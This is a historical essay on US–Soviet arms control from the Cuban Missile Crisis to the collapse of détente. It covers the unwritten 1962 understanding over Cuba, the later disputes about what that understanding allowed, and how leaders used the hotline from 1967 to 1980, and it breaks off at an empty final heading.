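# Arms control after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the collapse of détente

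## The October 1962 crisis and the arms control talks that preceded it

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. It ended without war. Within a year the two governments had opened a direct communications link, the hotline, and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the 1970s they limited their missiles and agreed on rules for their navies. By January 1980 the good relations behind those later agreements had broken down.

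All of this was arms control, which means agreed limits on weapons or military conduct between states that remain rivals. Disarmament is the more ambitious aim of abolishing weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling thought disarmament too narrow an idea. In an essay first published in 1960, he was interested in "military collaboration with potential enemies" that would make war less likely, or less violent if it came (Schelling, 2005).

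Détente usually refers to the easing of US–Soviet relations that peaked between 1972 and 1975, but the word is older. On the worst day of the crisis, President Kennedy offered to consider proposals for a "detente affecting NATO and the Warsaw Pact", the two opposing alliances in Europe (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*).

| Date | Event |
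|---|---|
| 16–28 October 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 20 June 1963 | Washington and Moscow sign the hotline agreement; the link opens on 30 August |
| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 30 September 1971 | The two powers sign an agreement on nuclear accidents and another that adds satellite circuits to the hotline |
| May 1972 | In Moscow they sign rules for encounters at sea, the first limits on missiles and missile defences (SALT I), and a statement of principles |
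| June 1973 | They sign the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War |
| June 1979 | They sign SALT II, a second agreement on missiles and bombers |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan |
| January 1980 | President Jimmy Carter asks the Senate to put off its consideration of SALT II |

### The thirteen days

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy was told about them on the 16th. His advisers first considered air strikes, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade, which his government called a "quarantine" for reasons of international law. He announced it on television on 22 October and planned to bomb the sites and invade if it failed. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of six decades of scholarship, reports that Kennedy told the military to be ready by 29 or 30 October. That left about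 a week to reach a settlement by letter.

An invasion would have been more dangerous than Kennedy knew. Morgan counts 164 Soviet nuclear warheads sent to Cuba, of which 104 were for short-range weapons and bombers that Soviet troops could have used against a landing force. American officials learned about those 104 only in 1992. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) therefore counts the crisis as lasting 59 days, from the arrival of the first warheads on 4 October to their departure on 1 December. US intelligence detected none of the warheads during that time.

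Letters between Moscow and Washington travelled slowly. One from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate it and cable it home, and the White House received it about eleven and a half hours later, at 9:15 p.m., according to the times on the cable printed with *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Meanwhile, both sides improvised other channels. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, had opened an informal one to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. A Soviet intelligence officer was passing hints about a deal to an ABC News reporter, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*.

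The letter was also hard to interpret. In the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev offered to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and he suggested that after an American pledge not to invade Cuba "the question of armaments would disappear". Readers have usually taken this as an offer to withdraw the missiles in return for the pledge, but his words were vaguer. Kennedy stated that bargain plainly in his answer, where he listed the terms "as I read your letter".

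Before that answer went out, Khrushchev sent a second message, which Radio Moscow began to broadcast at 9 a.m. Washington time on 27 October. In it he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's officials thought a committee had drafted it. The CIA believed Khrushchev was under pressure from colleagues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026). Historians are now sure he wrote both letters himself, Morgan reports. Just after sending the first, he had read a translated newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that proposed this exchange, and he decided he could get more.

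Miller (2020) argues in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the glaring deficiency exposed by the crisis was that the two governments could not communicate in time. This seems right about the delay, but it is less clear that a faster link would have prevented the misreading. Miller also acknowledges that ambiguity can sometimes help defuse a crisis. It helped here because Kennedy could answer Khrushchev's first letter without addressing the demand about Turkey in the second.

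### What nobody had ordered

The most alarming events of 27 October began when an American U-2 collecting traces of Soviet nuclear tests near the North Pole lost its way and strayed more than three hundred miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the US Air Force sent two fighters to meet it. Because American forces were on high alert, the American fighters carried nuclear-tipped missiles in place of their usual ones. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that they would have had no other weapons to use against the Soviet planes. The U-2 got home, and the next day Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether such a plane might not easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

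Over Cuba, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 against Khrushchev's orders, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The crew expected an invasion at any moment and thought the plane was photographing targets for it. The commanding general was absent, so his deputy gave permission to fire. Kennedy had said earlier that he would respond to a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, but he now decided against it. His advisers couldn't explain why Moscow would destroy a plane while offering a deal, and they had no way to confirm that Moscow hadn't ordered the shootdown.

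The US Navy was hunting four Soviet submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, and dropping small practice charges to signal them to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the captains. When the submarine B-59 surfaced that night with exhausted batteries, Captain Valentin Savitsky saw searchlights, low-flying aircraft and warning fire, and thought he was under attack. Fellow submariners, in accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), recalled that he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

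None of the men who reported the order witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his one known public statement, in 1997, he left out his own part and described the danger only as hypothetical. Popular versions in which he vetoes a launch, such as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, go beyond the testimony. Morgan judges that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people once thought.

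A direct line between the capitals might have helped with the lost U-2, since Kennedy could have explained the flight while the plane was still in the air. It would not have helped with Savitsky or the missile crew in Cuba. In those incidents, frightened officers acted on their own reading of events. If anything can prevent this, it is rules that both forces know in advance.

### The settlement

Kennedy's letter of 27 October contained the public terms. The Soviet Union would remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations observation and send no more. In return the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion, once arrangements to check the removal were in place.

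One further term was kept secret. That evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Jupiters in Turkey would be gone within four or five months. He denied that this was a trade, saying the missiles were NATO's business, but he was speaking on the President's instructions. Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. According to Kornbluh's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a private letter on 29 October confirming the arrangement, and Kennedy returned it the next day, explaining that such a document could ruin his political career if it ever surfaced.

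Khrushchev accepted the deal by radio at 9 a.m. Washington time on 28 October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev Make a Deal* (2026). Kennedy replied that afternoon "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). He added that events had been nearing a point where they "could have become unmanageable", and expressed regret for the stray U-2. So the two leaders closed the deal over public radio because it was quicker than going through their embassies.

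Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to let inspectors into the country, so American ships photographed the departing missiles at sea, and Kennedy never gave a formal pledge against invasion. He lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw a group of bombers. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, and the full story of the promise stayed secret until 1989. The historian Philip Nash, whom the National Security Archive (2023) cites, calls the exchange the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War. It was unusual in being oral and secret, but both sides dismantled working nuclear missiles because the other had agreed to do the same.

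### What was on the table before October

Hardly any of the ideas that became prominent after the crisis were new. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts met on the subject in Geneva in 1958 but reached no conclusion. Talks on a nuclear test ban also began in 1958. *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, says both efforts "flamed out" but credits President Dwight Eisenhower for trying.

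The hotline had advocates too. In September 1960, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) discussed war by accident, false alarm or mischief. Schelling credited the novel *Red Alert*, the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*, with making the superpowers more aware of the value of direct communication. Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, pestered the 1960 presidential candidates in person about a hotline, according to *High-Stakes Hotline*, a feature in the local newspaper 27east.

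By July 1962, three months before the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had made similar written proposals for better communications between heads of government. The first Soviet draft treaty, in March, had contained no such provision. In April the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, a treaty outline that included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. In July the Soviet Union amended its draft to include improved communications between them, along with advance notice of large military movements and an exchange of military missions.

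These proposals stalled because they belonged to plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate its measures from the rest of its programme. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper proposing measures to reduce risk, including a communications link, which governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link in April 1963.

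### Created or hastened

Writers on the hotline mostly lean towards the view that the crisis hastened the agreements that followed rather than created them. The parliamentarians' network PNND dates drafts of a hotline to 1954 and describes the crisis as the "final, compelling impetus". The date looks too early, since the Soviet proposals of that year concerned surprise attack, and Miller traces the idea of a link to 1958. But he agrees that the crisis suddenly made a stalled proposal feasible.

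The crisis may have done more than hasten the agreement on a direct communications link. Before October 1962, neither government had been willing to agree to the link separately from a broader treaty. Having a draft ready was not enough, since both sides had also proposed advance notice of military movements and exchanges of military missions, and neither measure became an agreement in 1963. The link most likely succeeded because the leaders had just spent a week waiting for each other's letters, though this explanation can't be tested.

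In their letters of 28 October, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* presents together, Khrushchev asked to "continue the exchange of views" on banning nuclear weapons and on disarmament, and Kennedy named the spread of nuclear weapons and a test ban as priorities. Both men were returning to subjects discussed before the crisis. If the earlier talks had failed because the two sides were not frightened enough, the crisis changed that, but fear alone would not have settled a disagreement over inspection. American officials had also discussed withdrawing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in 1961, but held back, Morgan writes, because withdrawal might look weak.

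The United States and the Soviet Union did not reach agreements on nuclear accidents and encounters at sea until 1971 and 1972, although the events of 27 October 1962 might seem to have made these the most urgent. So long a delay weakens the case that the crisis caused them.

A measure can last in three senses. It is *in force* while it legally binds the parties. It is *observed* while they keep to it, whether or not the law obliges them to. It is *used* while they still operate it, which matters most for channels and procedures. A measure can last in one sense but not another. The hotline has worked continuously since 1963, yet Miller notes that it carried no messages in the tense weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The promise about the Jupiters was never in force, and Robert Kennedy had handed back the letter meant to record it, but President Kennedy kept the promise.

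## The unwritten settlement over Cuba, 1962 to 1979

In the letters that ended the crisis, the Soviet Union agreed to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba and the United States agreed not to invade. Of the measures that followed the crisis, this one was most clearly caused by it, because the two governments had not been negotiating anything like it before October 1962. It was also the least formal, since nobody signed it and the letters never defined "offensive". Officials in Washington called it "the understanding", and in 1979 they were still arguing about what it covered.

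### Why it never became a treaty

Castro's refusal to admit inspectors left the bargain incomplete, since Kennedy had made his assurance conditional on inspection. In New York, John McCloy for the United States and Vasily Kuznetsov for the Soviet Union tried and failed to turn it into a formal text. In 1970 President Richard Nixon asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for the precise wording of the understanding. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1970), whose file copy is marked "Not going to Pres.", described it as implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

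On 11 December 1962 Khrushchev urged Kennedy to put both sides' commitments in writing and register them with the United Nations. This was a fair request, because the Soviet Union had already shipped out its missiles and bombers, while the American promise was long-term and much harder to demonstrate. Khrushchev also wanted the promise to outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied three days later that he needed assurances too, both that the weapons would stay out and that Cuba would not attack its neighbours.

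Inspection was probably not the only obstacle to a treaty. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy asked the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, how he could know that the same thing would not happen again in a month, or that China would not supply the weapons instead. He told his National Security Council that he wanted to "reserve our right to invade" if civil war broke out in Cuba, if guerrillas were active elsewhere in Latin America, or if offensive weapons returned, according to the Deseret News' *Documents show JFK retreated from his pledge not to invade Cuba*. Because he wanted those exceptions, he would have found a treaty awkward even with full inspection. His public statement of 20 November was therefore conditional. There would be "peace in the Caribbean" if the weapons stayed out under adequate verification and Cuba did not export aggression.

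The United States relied on flights over the island instead of inspectors. High-altitude photographs were good for finding missile sites but much less useful for determining the purpose of a dock or a barracks, which was largely what the later disputes were about.

### Cienfuegos, 1970

On 4 August 1970 Yuli Vorontsov, then the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington, complained to Kissinger about renewed activity by Cuban exiles. He said that Moscow still held to the understanding and expected Washington to do the same. Three days later Kissinger reaffirmed the understanding on Nixon's behalf. He said that the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's government, and that it interpreted the Soviet promise as ruling out all offensive weapons and all nuclear weapons on Cuban soil.

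Within weeks, American U-2 photographs showed new construction in the bay of Cienfuegos. A submarine tender, a floating workshop and supply ship, had tied up to four heavy buoys, and two support barges were in the harbour. On an island in the bay stood barracks, a wharf and sports grounds. Richard Helms, the CIA director, told the National Security Council on 23 September that the sports grounds were for soccer, not baseball, which suggested that the residents would be Soviet. None of this had been there about four weeks earlier.

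The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a base would let Soviet missile submarines spend much more time on patrol, the equivalent of enlarging the fleet by about a third. Kissinger thought the gain was marginal, since submarines already off the East Coast could hit most American targets. He worried more about what it would mean politically if the United States let the base stand.

The base did not obviously break the bargain. Nixon called the understanding "nebulous" at the meeting on 23 September, and his Secretary of State, William Rogers, called it "very fuzzy". Kissinger said there was no agreement as such, only a series of parallel statements. The 1962 letters were about weapons in Cuba, but a submarine that called for repairs would take its missiles with it when it left. William Hyland, of the National Security Council staff, warned Kissinger that Washington could hardly forbid Cuba to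 improve a port and might end up "making a crisis over three barges and one submarine tender".

Kissinger took one position in public and another in private. On 25 September the Pentagon released details of the Soviet activity by mistake, and the White House responded as though it did not yet know whether there was a base. That evening Kissinger told Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, that Washington knew there was one and had feigned doubt so that Moscow could withdraw without a public confrontation. If the tender left, the United States would treat the affair as a training exercise. Dobrynin asked whether the alleged base violated the understanding. Kissinger called this a legalistic question, though he believed the base did violate it. He said that, whatever the wording, nobody in 1962 had intended to let sea-based missiles replace the land-based ones.

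Over lunch on 1 October, Vorontsov complained that the United States kept bases overseas but objected that the Soviet Union might get one. He was speaking to Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who later wrote histories of the crisis and of détente. But when Moscow replied formally on 6 October, it claimed no right to a base and said it was doing nothing in Cuba that contradicted the understanding. Dobrynin added that submarines might still call at Cuban ports, though not "in an operational capacity".

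Kissinger then supplied some of the definition that the 1962 letters lacked. In a note of 9 October he listed what the United States understood the Soviet Union would not do in Cuba:

- store nuclear weapons, or load them on or off ships;
- build repair yards for submarines or surface ships;
- base tenders there, or keep them there for long periods;
- build communications facilities for submarines.

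The note applied to vessels armed with nuclear-capable missiles for use against surface targets. Dobrynin telephoned at 10:20 that night to check that the clause on repair yards was also limited to those vessels. Kissinger confirmed that it was, but once again neither side signed anything.

The settlement had a drawback for the United States, because Kissinger's note did not mention port visits and Soviet submarines continued to make them. The Joint Chiefs' liaison officer had told Kissinger that he would have liked to keep out submarines armed with cruise missiles as well. But they had already visited without an American protest, and he feared that challenging them now would make the note less credible. The Soviet Union did give up the base, however. Crall and Martin (2012), in *Cool Hand Nuke*, attribute this to Nixon's decision not to present the matter as a crisis. That seems right, although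 Kissinger's private threats were also part of the method.

### The MiG-23s, 1978

The next dispute was about aircraft. By November 1978 American intelligence believed that Cuba might have a dozen Soviet MiG-23 fighters. Some were interceptors, built to fight other planes. Others were ground-attack aircraft, either the F, the normal export model, or the D, some of which the Soviet air force apparently used for nuclear missions. The Americans could not tell which version Cuba had.

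President Carter's senior advisers discussed the planes at a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. None thought that Moscow had sent the aircraft to undermine the understanding. It might simply have been modernising the Cuban air force or preparing it for operations in Africa. They nevertheless agreed that the ground-attack versions were offensive weapons and violated the understandings of 1962 and 1970. But they were willing to "rationalize" one or two of them for a while, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a violation.

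The advisers had wanted Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to tell Dobrynin that the planes were a violation and could endanger ratification of the SALT treaty. On 14 November Vance gave him a milder warning, that questions "would certainly be raised in this country" about whether the aircraft were consistent with the understanding. Moscow replied five days later that the planes belonged to the same class as aircraft that had been in Cuba for a long time. According to Brzezinski's 1978 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Carter chose to ask for Soviet confirmation of what the planes were, and to warn that more ground-attack MiG-23s would seriously harm relations. So the planes already in Cuba stayed, and the two governments never agreed on whether the understanding allowed them.

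This was easy, but the limit did not last. Gates (1982), in *MIG-23s Delivered to Cuba*, discussed reports of four more ground-attack aircraft, which would probably form the core of a second Cuban squadron together with four trainers. Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, also observed that all modern combat aircraft can deliver nuclear weapons, including the MiG-21s that Cuba already had. If so, nuclear capability had never been a workable test for which aircraft were forbidden.

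### The brigade, 1979

In 1979 the United States identified Soviet troops in Cuba who had probably been there since the missile crisis. The *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* traces how this happened. In August 1978 the CIA told the President that a Soviet ground unit might have been training in Cuba since 1977. Early in 1979 analysts reviewed all the clues they had, and in mid-July they concluded that there was a Soviet brigade separate from the military advisers Washington already knew about. They could not establish its size, organisation or mission.

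On 17 July Senator Richard Stone of Florida said publicly that Soviet combat troops might be in Cuba in violation of the 1962 agreement. At the end of August Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that the brigade was there. NZPA-Reuter's *Carter team sets line on Cuba brigade* reported that Washington estimated the brigade at 2,000 to 3,000 combat troops, while Moscow and Havana said the men belonged to a training unit.

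The 1962 letters gave Stone little support. Khrushchev had written on 26 October that an American promise not to invade Cuba would end the need for Soviet "military specialists" there. But when Kennedy listed the terms the next day, he mentioned only weapons. At a press conference on 5 September 1979, Vance objected that the brigade ran counter to long-held American policies. He acknowledged that it lacked the aircraft and ships to attack the United States, but said the status quo was not acceptable. Carter also called the status quo unacceptable two days later.

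Having said so, they needed Moscow to change something. Soviet diplomats delivered a message saying a training centre had existed in Cuba for seventeen years. Brement thought the message could have been much more polemical and that Moscow might be looking for a way out (*Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff*). But Moscow would not withdraw the men. Vance met Dobrynin five times and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, twice without persuading them, according to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*. In a message published by the Wilson Center (1979), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, urged Carter to drop what he called an "artificially contrived issue".

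American officials disagreed about what the brigade was for. The Army's intelligence staff wanted to warn that it gave Moscow a force for emergencies elsewhere in the hemisphere. A CIA official dismissed this as "quite far-fetched" in the agency's *The Army Dissent Issue*.

Carter backed down in a television address on 1 October (State Department, 1979). He accepted Soviet assurances about the unit's future role, and announced closer surveillance of Cuba and a new military headquarters in Florida. The brigade stayed in Cuba, and the dispute had taken up a month in which the Senate was considering SALT II. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director at the time, later called the episode the most serious intelligence failure of his tenure in *The stupidity of "intelligence"*, far more significant than the failure to forecast the fall of the Shah of Iran.

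### Did the vagueness help?

The best argument for the vague bargain is that a precise one was not available. A treaty would have required Castro to accept inspectors and Kennedy to give up exceptions he wanted to keep. The central terms were clear enough without a treaty, since everybody knew that ballistic missiles were forbidden on Cuban soil. The Soviet Union never sent them back before it dissolved in 1991, and the United States did not invade. The informality also made the bargain easy to extend. Kissinger and Dobrynin took about two weeks to make it cover submarine bases, and neither government had to admit that anyone had broken it.

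The evidence that the unwritten settlement invited Soviet probing is weaker than American officials believed. Kissinger read the construction at Cienfuegos as a test of American permissiveness, after Soviet naval visits and bomber flights had drawn little reaction. This is plausible, but he inferred it from Soviet behaviour, not from any knowledge of discussions in Moscow. He also thought it suspicious that Vorontsov had asked to reaffirm the understanding just before construction began, on what he called the "flimsy pretext" of a threat to Cuba. There was some basis for claiming a threat. Viron Vaky of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger in October that Alpha 66, an exile group based in Miami, had carried out three or four infiltration raids since May.

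Nixon was also tempted to test the limits of the bargain. At the meeting on 23 September he asked whether the CIA could restart its exile programme against Cuba, and said he did not want to restrain the exiles. Only the month before, Kissinger had cited the Coast Guard's protection of a Soviet ship from the exiles as a sign of American good faith.

The false alarms are the more serious objection to leaving the settlement unwritten. A treaty listing the Soviet forces allowed to remain in Cuba would have given analysts something to compare the brigade with in 1979. But vagueness does not explain why Vance and Carter publicly rejected a status quo they had no means of changing. In 1970 and 1978, American officials had kept their demands mostly private, which made it easier to settle for less.

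Secrecy also did damage, however, because the people who had to judge Soviet compliance did not always know what had been agreed. In a covering note to the 1982 memorandum from Gates, the head of the CIA's office for African and Latin American analysis wrote that his analysts had never received the text of the 1962 agreement. As far as they understood it, the agreement almost certainly did not cover the MiG-23s, although Carter's advisers had agreed in 1978 that it did.

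## The hotline between Washington and Moscow

On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed the memorandum that set up the hotline. Unlike the bargain over Cuba, it had a signed text and a technical annex. Miller counts it as the two powers' first bilateral arms control agreement, although it limited no weapons or forces. It gave their leaders a faster way to write to each other.

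### From a telephone to a teletype

Schelling and Gorkin, the magazine editor, first suggested a hotline to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), one of three studies by Eszter and Agnes Simon of how leaders used the link. In 1960 both Khrushchev and Kennedy showed interest. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, recommended proposing a direct telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961. Nobody brought it up there, but a crisis over Berlin that summer revived the State Department's interest, and Khrushchev privately confirmed that he was interested too.

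The United States proposed the link in a December 1962 paper that was mostly about mistakes. It warned that one side could take the other's accident for a deliberate act, and that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in April 1963, and the two sides settled the details in only eleven weeks. On 10 June, Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the link would help avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions".

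Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, add another motive, that the leaders needed a channel they could believe as well as a fast one. Khrushchev had promised Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, and when the promise turned out to be false, Kennedy had reason to doubt anything that reached him through the existing channels. The two men may have felt this need, but it is harder to find in their governments' documents. The December paper was about accident, miscalculation and failed communication.

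The memorandum reserved the link for use "in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The main circuit was a telegraph cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each end had teletype machines, which printed text that an operator typed at the other end. Coding tapes scrambled the messages. Each side prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered a matching set through its embassy, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

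The hotline carried written messages, although films usually show a red telephone and Rusk had wanted a telephone. The planners chose writing because they feared that a conversation could make war more likely. A leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or agree to something in haste, and an interpreter working quickly might get a word wrong. Writing gave both leaders time to think about what they were sending and what they had received.

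### Nineteen messages in June 1967

The Simons count eleven episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War. Scholars know most about the first, the Six-Day War of June 1967, because it is the only one whose messages are readily accessible. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping on 23 May, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

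Before the war, President Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, Khrushchev's successor as premier, wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels and did not use the hotline. Johnson wrote on 22 May, and Kosygin took five days to reply. Kosygin did not answer Johnson's next letter. Once the fighting started, they wrote to each other only by hotline.

| Date | Messages between the leaders | Main subjects |
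|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 2 | Appeals to end the fighting |
| 6 June | 4 | Terms for a ceasefire; Soviet press reports that American planes had joined the war |
| 7 June | 2 | Getting both sides to observe the ceasefire |
| 8 June | 5 | The ceasefire; the attack on the USS *Liberty* |
| 9 June | 0 | |
| 10 June | 6 | A Soviet threat to intervene; Israel's advance into Syria |

That makes 19 messages. American officials also used the link on 5 June to resend a cable from Rusk to Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, which brings the total to the 20 that Miller reports. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English. Kosygin started every exchange except the one about the *Liberty*.

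The times of the messages show that little of the delay now came from the equipment. The war began at about 9:45 a.m. Moscow time on 5 June, and Kosygin sent his first message at 3:45 p.m. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, apparently decided on his second message at a meeting that ended at 3 a.m. on 6 June, but he did not send it until 1:34 p.m. Johnson's answer reached Moscow at 6:43 p.m. By then the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had been talking in New York for 45 minutes, and the Soviet ambassador learned from his American colleague what Johnson had written.

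Moscow's communications with its own mission in New York were even slower, which limited the usefulness of a fast link between leaders. Simon and Simon describe a Soviet deputy foreign minister telephoning the mission on an open line, against normal security practice, to say that new instructions were coming. That evening the ambassador confirmed that his government accepted a simple ceasefire. Forty-five minutes later Kosygin told Johnson the same thing by hotline, although Johnson already knew.

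On two occasions the hotline worked as its designers had hoped. On 6 June Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American planes were taking part in the war. He pointed out that Kosygin could check, since "you know where our carriers are". An American diplomat had already made a similar complaint in Moscow without much effect. This time the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and the Soviet press dropped the accusations. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American officials kept denying the charge for days.

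The other occasion came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson was sending forces to the scene, and Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war. He told Kosygin that "investigation is the sole purpose" of the move. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack until then, passed the assurance to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Of the hotline's uses in 1967, this came closest to clearing up an incident like the stray U-2 flight of October 1962.

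Two days later, Israeli troops were advancing into Syria despite the ceasefire, and the Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel. Two hours after the break, Kosygin wrote to Johnson over the hotline that unless the fighting stopped, his government would take any necessary action, including military, and that this might bring the two powers "into a clash, which may lead to a grave catastrophe". The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in return. He replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus, and he asked for Kosygin's help in reaching the Syrian government, since the United States no longer had an embassy there. Kosygin confirmed that he had contacted Damascus.

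The hotline's contribution to this outcome is hard to judge. Johnson had also ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast, which Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, later described as a signal of determination. Some historians think the fleet's move made Moscow back down. The Simons cite research finding that the orders went out too late to make a difference, and give most of the credit to level-headed decisions in Washington. Israel had also taken the Golan Heights by then and was ready to stop.

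### Pressure and reproach, 1971 to 1980

The next known use came in December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and his deputy, Alexander Haig, drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller observes that the hotline's creators did not intend it to be used this way. Nixon and Brezhnev used it again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, in which American forces went on nuclear alert. The Simons treat that war, like the 1967 war, as a crisis the superpowers managed by cooperating.

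President Carter strayed furthest from the hotline's original purpose. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, reconstruct six exchanges that he started with Brezhnev, containing at least ten messages and perhaps twelve.

| Subject | Carter wrote | Brezhnev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II negotiations | 4 March 1977 | Through ordinary channels |
| Civil war in Lebanon | 5 October 1978 | 6 October |
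| China's attack on Vietnam | 17 February 1979 | 18 February |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba | 25 September 1979 | 27 September |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 29 December 1979 | The same day |
| Unrest in Poland | 3 December 1980 | None |

None of these was a direct confrontation that seemed likely to end in nuclear war. Carter knew the link was for emergencies, because officials had briefed him on it before he took office. In March 1977 he used it to answer an angry letter from Brezhnev about arms control, hoping that a calm message sent by an unusual route would improve the tone. It helped somewhat, since Brezhnev's reply was more businesslike, but the choice of channel alarmed the Soviet government, which privately asked him not to use the hotline that way again.

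The message about Vietnam shows how a fast link can fail to clear up a suspicion. China had attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, about two weeks after the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited the United States. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he and Deng had not planned the attack together, but his message never said so. It condemned the attack, lectured Brezhnev on the use of force and asked for restraint. Brezhnev replied that such an appeal should go to China, mentioned Deng's visit and asked, "is this a simple coincidence?"

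In the dispute over the brigade in Cuba, Carter wrote warmly about working together, but he wanted Moscow to give way. Brezhnev wrote that the training centre there "will exist."

By the end of 1979, Carter and Brezhnev had stopped trying to be polite in their hotline messages. On 29 December, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter called the invasion "a clear threat to peace" and demanded a prompt withdrawal. He warned that Soviet conduct would otherwise damage relations between the two countries throughout the world. Carter described the message as the sharpest of his presidency. Brezhnev called the accusations "impermissible" and repeated that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter noted in the margin that the leaders who had supposedly asked for them were dead. Brezhnev also asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing warships near Iran and in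 the Persian Gulf. Carter then called the reply false on television, breaking the convention that hotline messages stayed private.

The last message on the list, in December 1980, was a 134-word notice that the United States was about to make a public statement on Poland, where Washington feared a Soviet invasion. Brezhnev did not answer. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had argued for sending the notice by hotline, saying that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations".

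The Simons explain this decline by treating the leaders who use the hotline as a very small community with an unwritten rule that they write as if they trusted each other. They coded the letters for feelings associated with trust, such as hope and empathy, and with distrust, such as anger and suspicion. They argue that Brezhnev put up with Carter's breaches, and later copied them, because refusing to answer might have destroyed the link, and that he could safely ignore Carter only after Carter lost the November 1980 election. The dates fit, but a simpler explanation for the silence over Poland is that Carter's message did not ask a question, and the Simons acknowledge that Brezhnev could have added little without giving in.

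### Does it help in a crisis?

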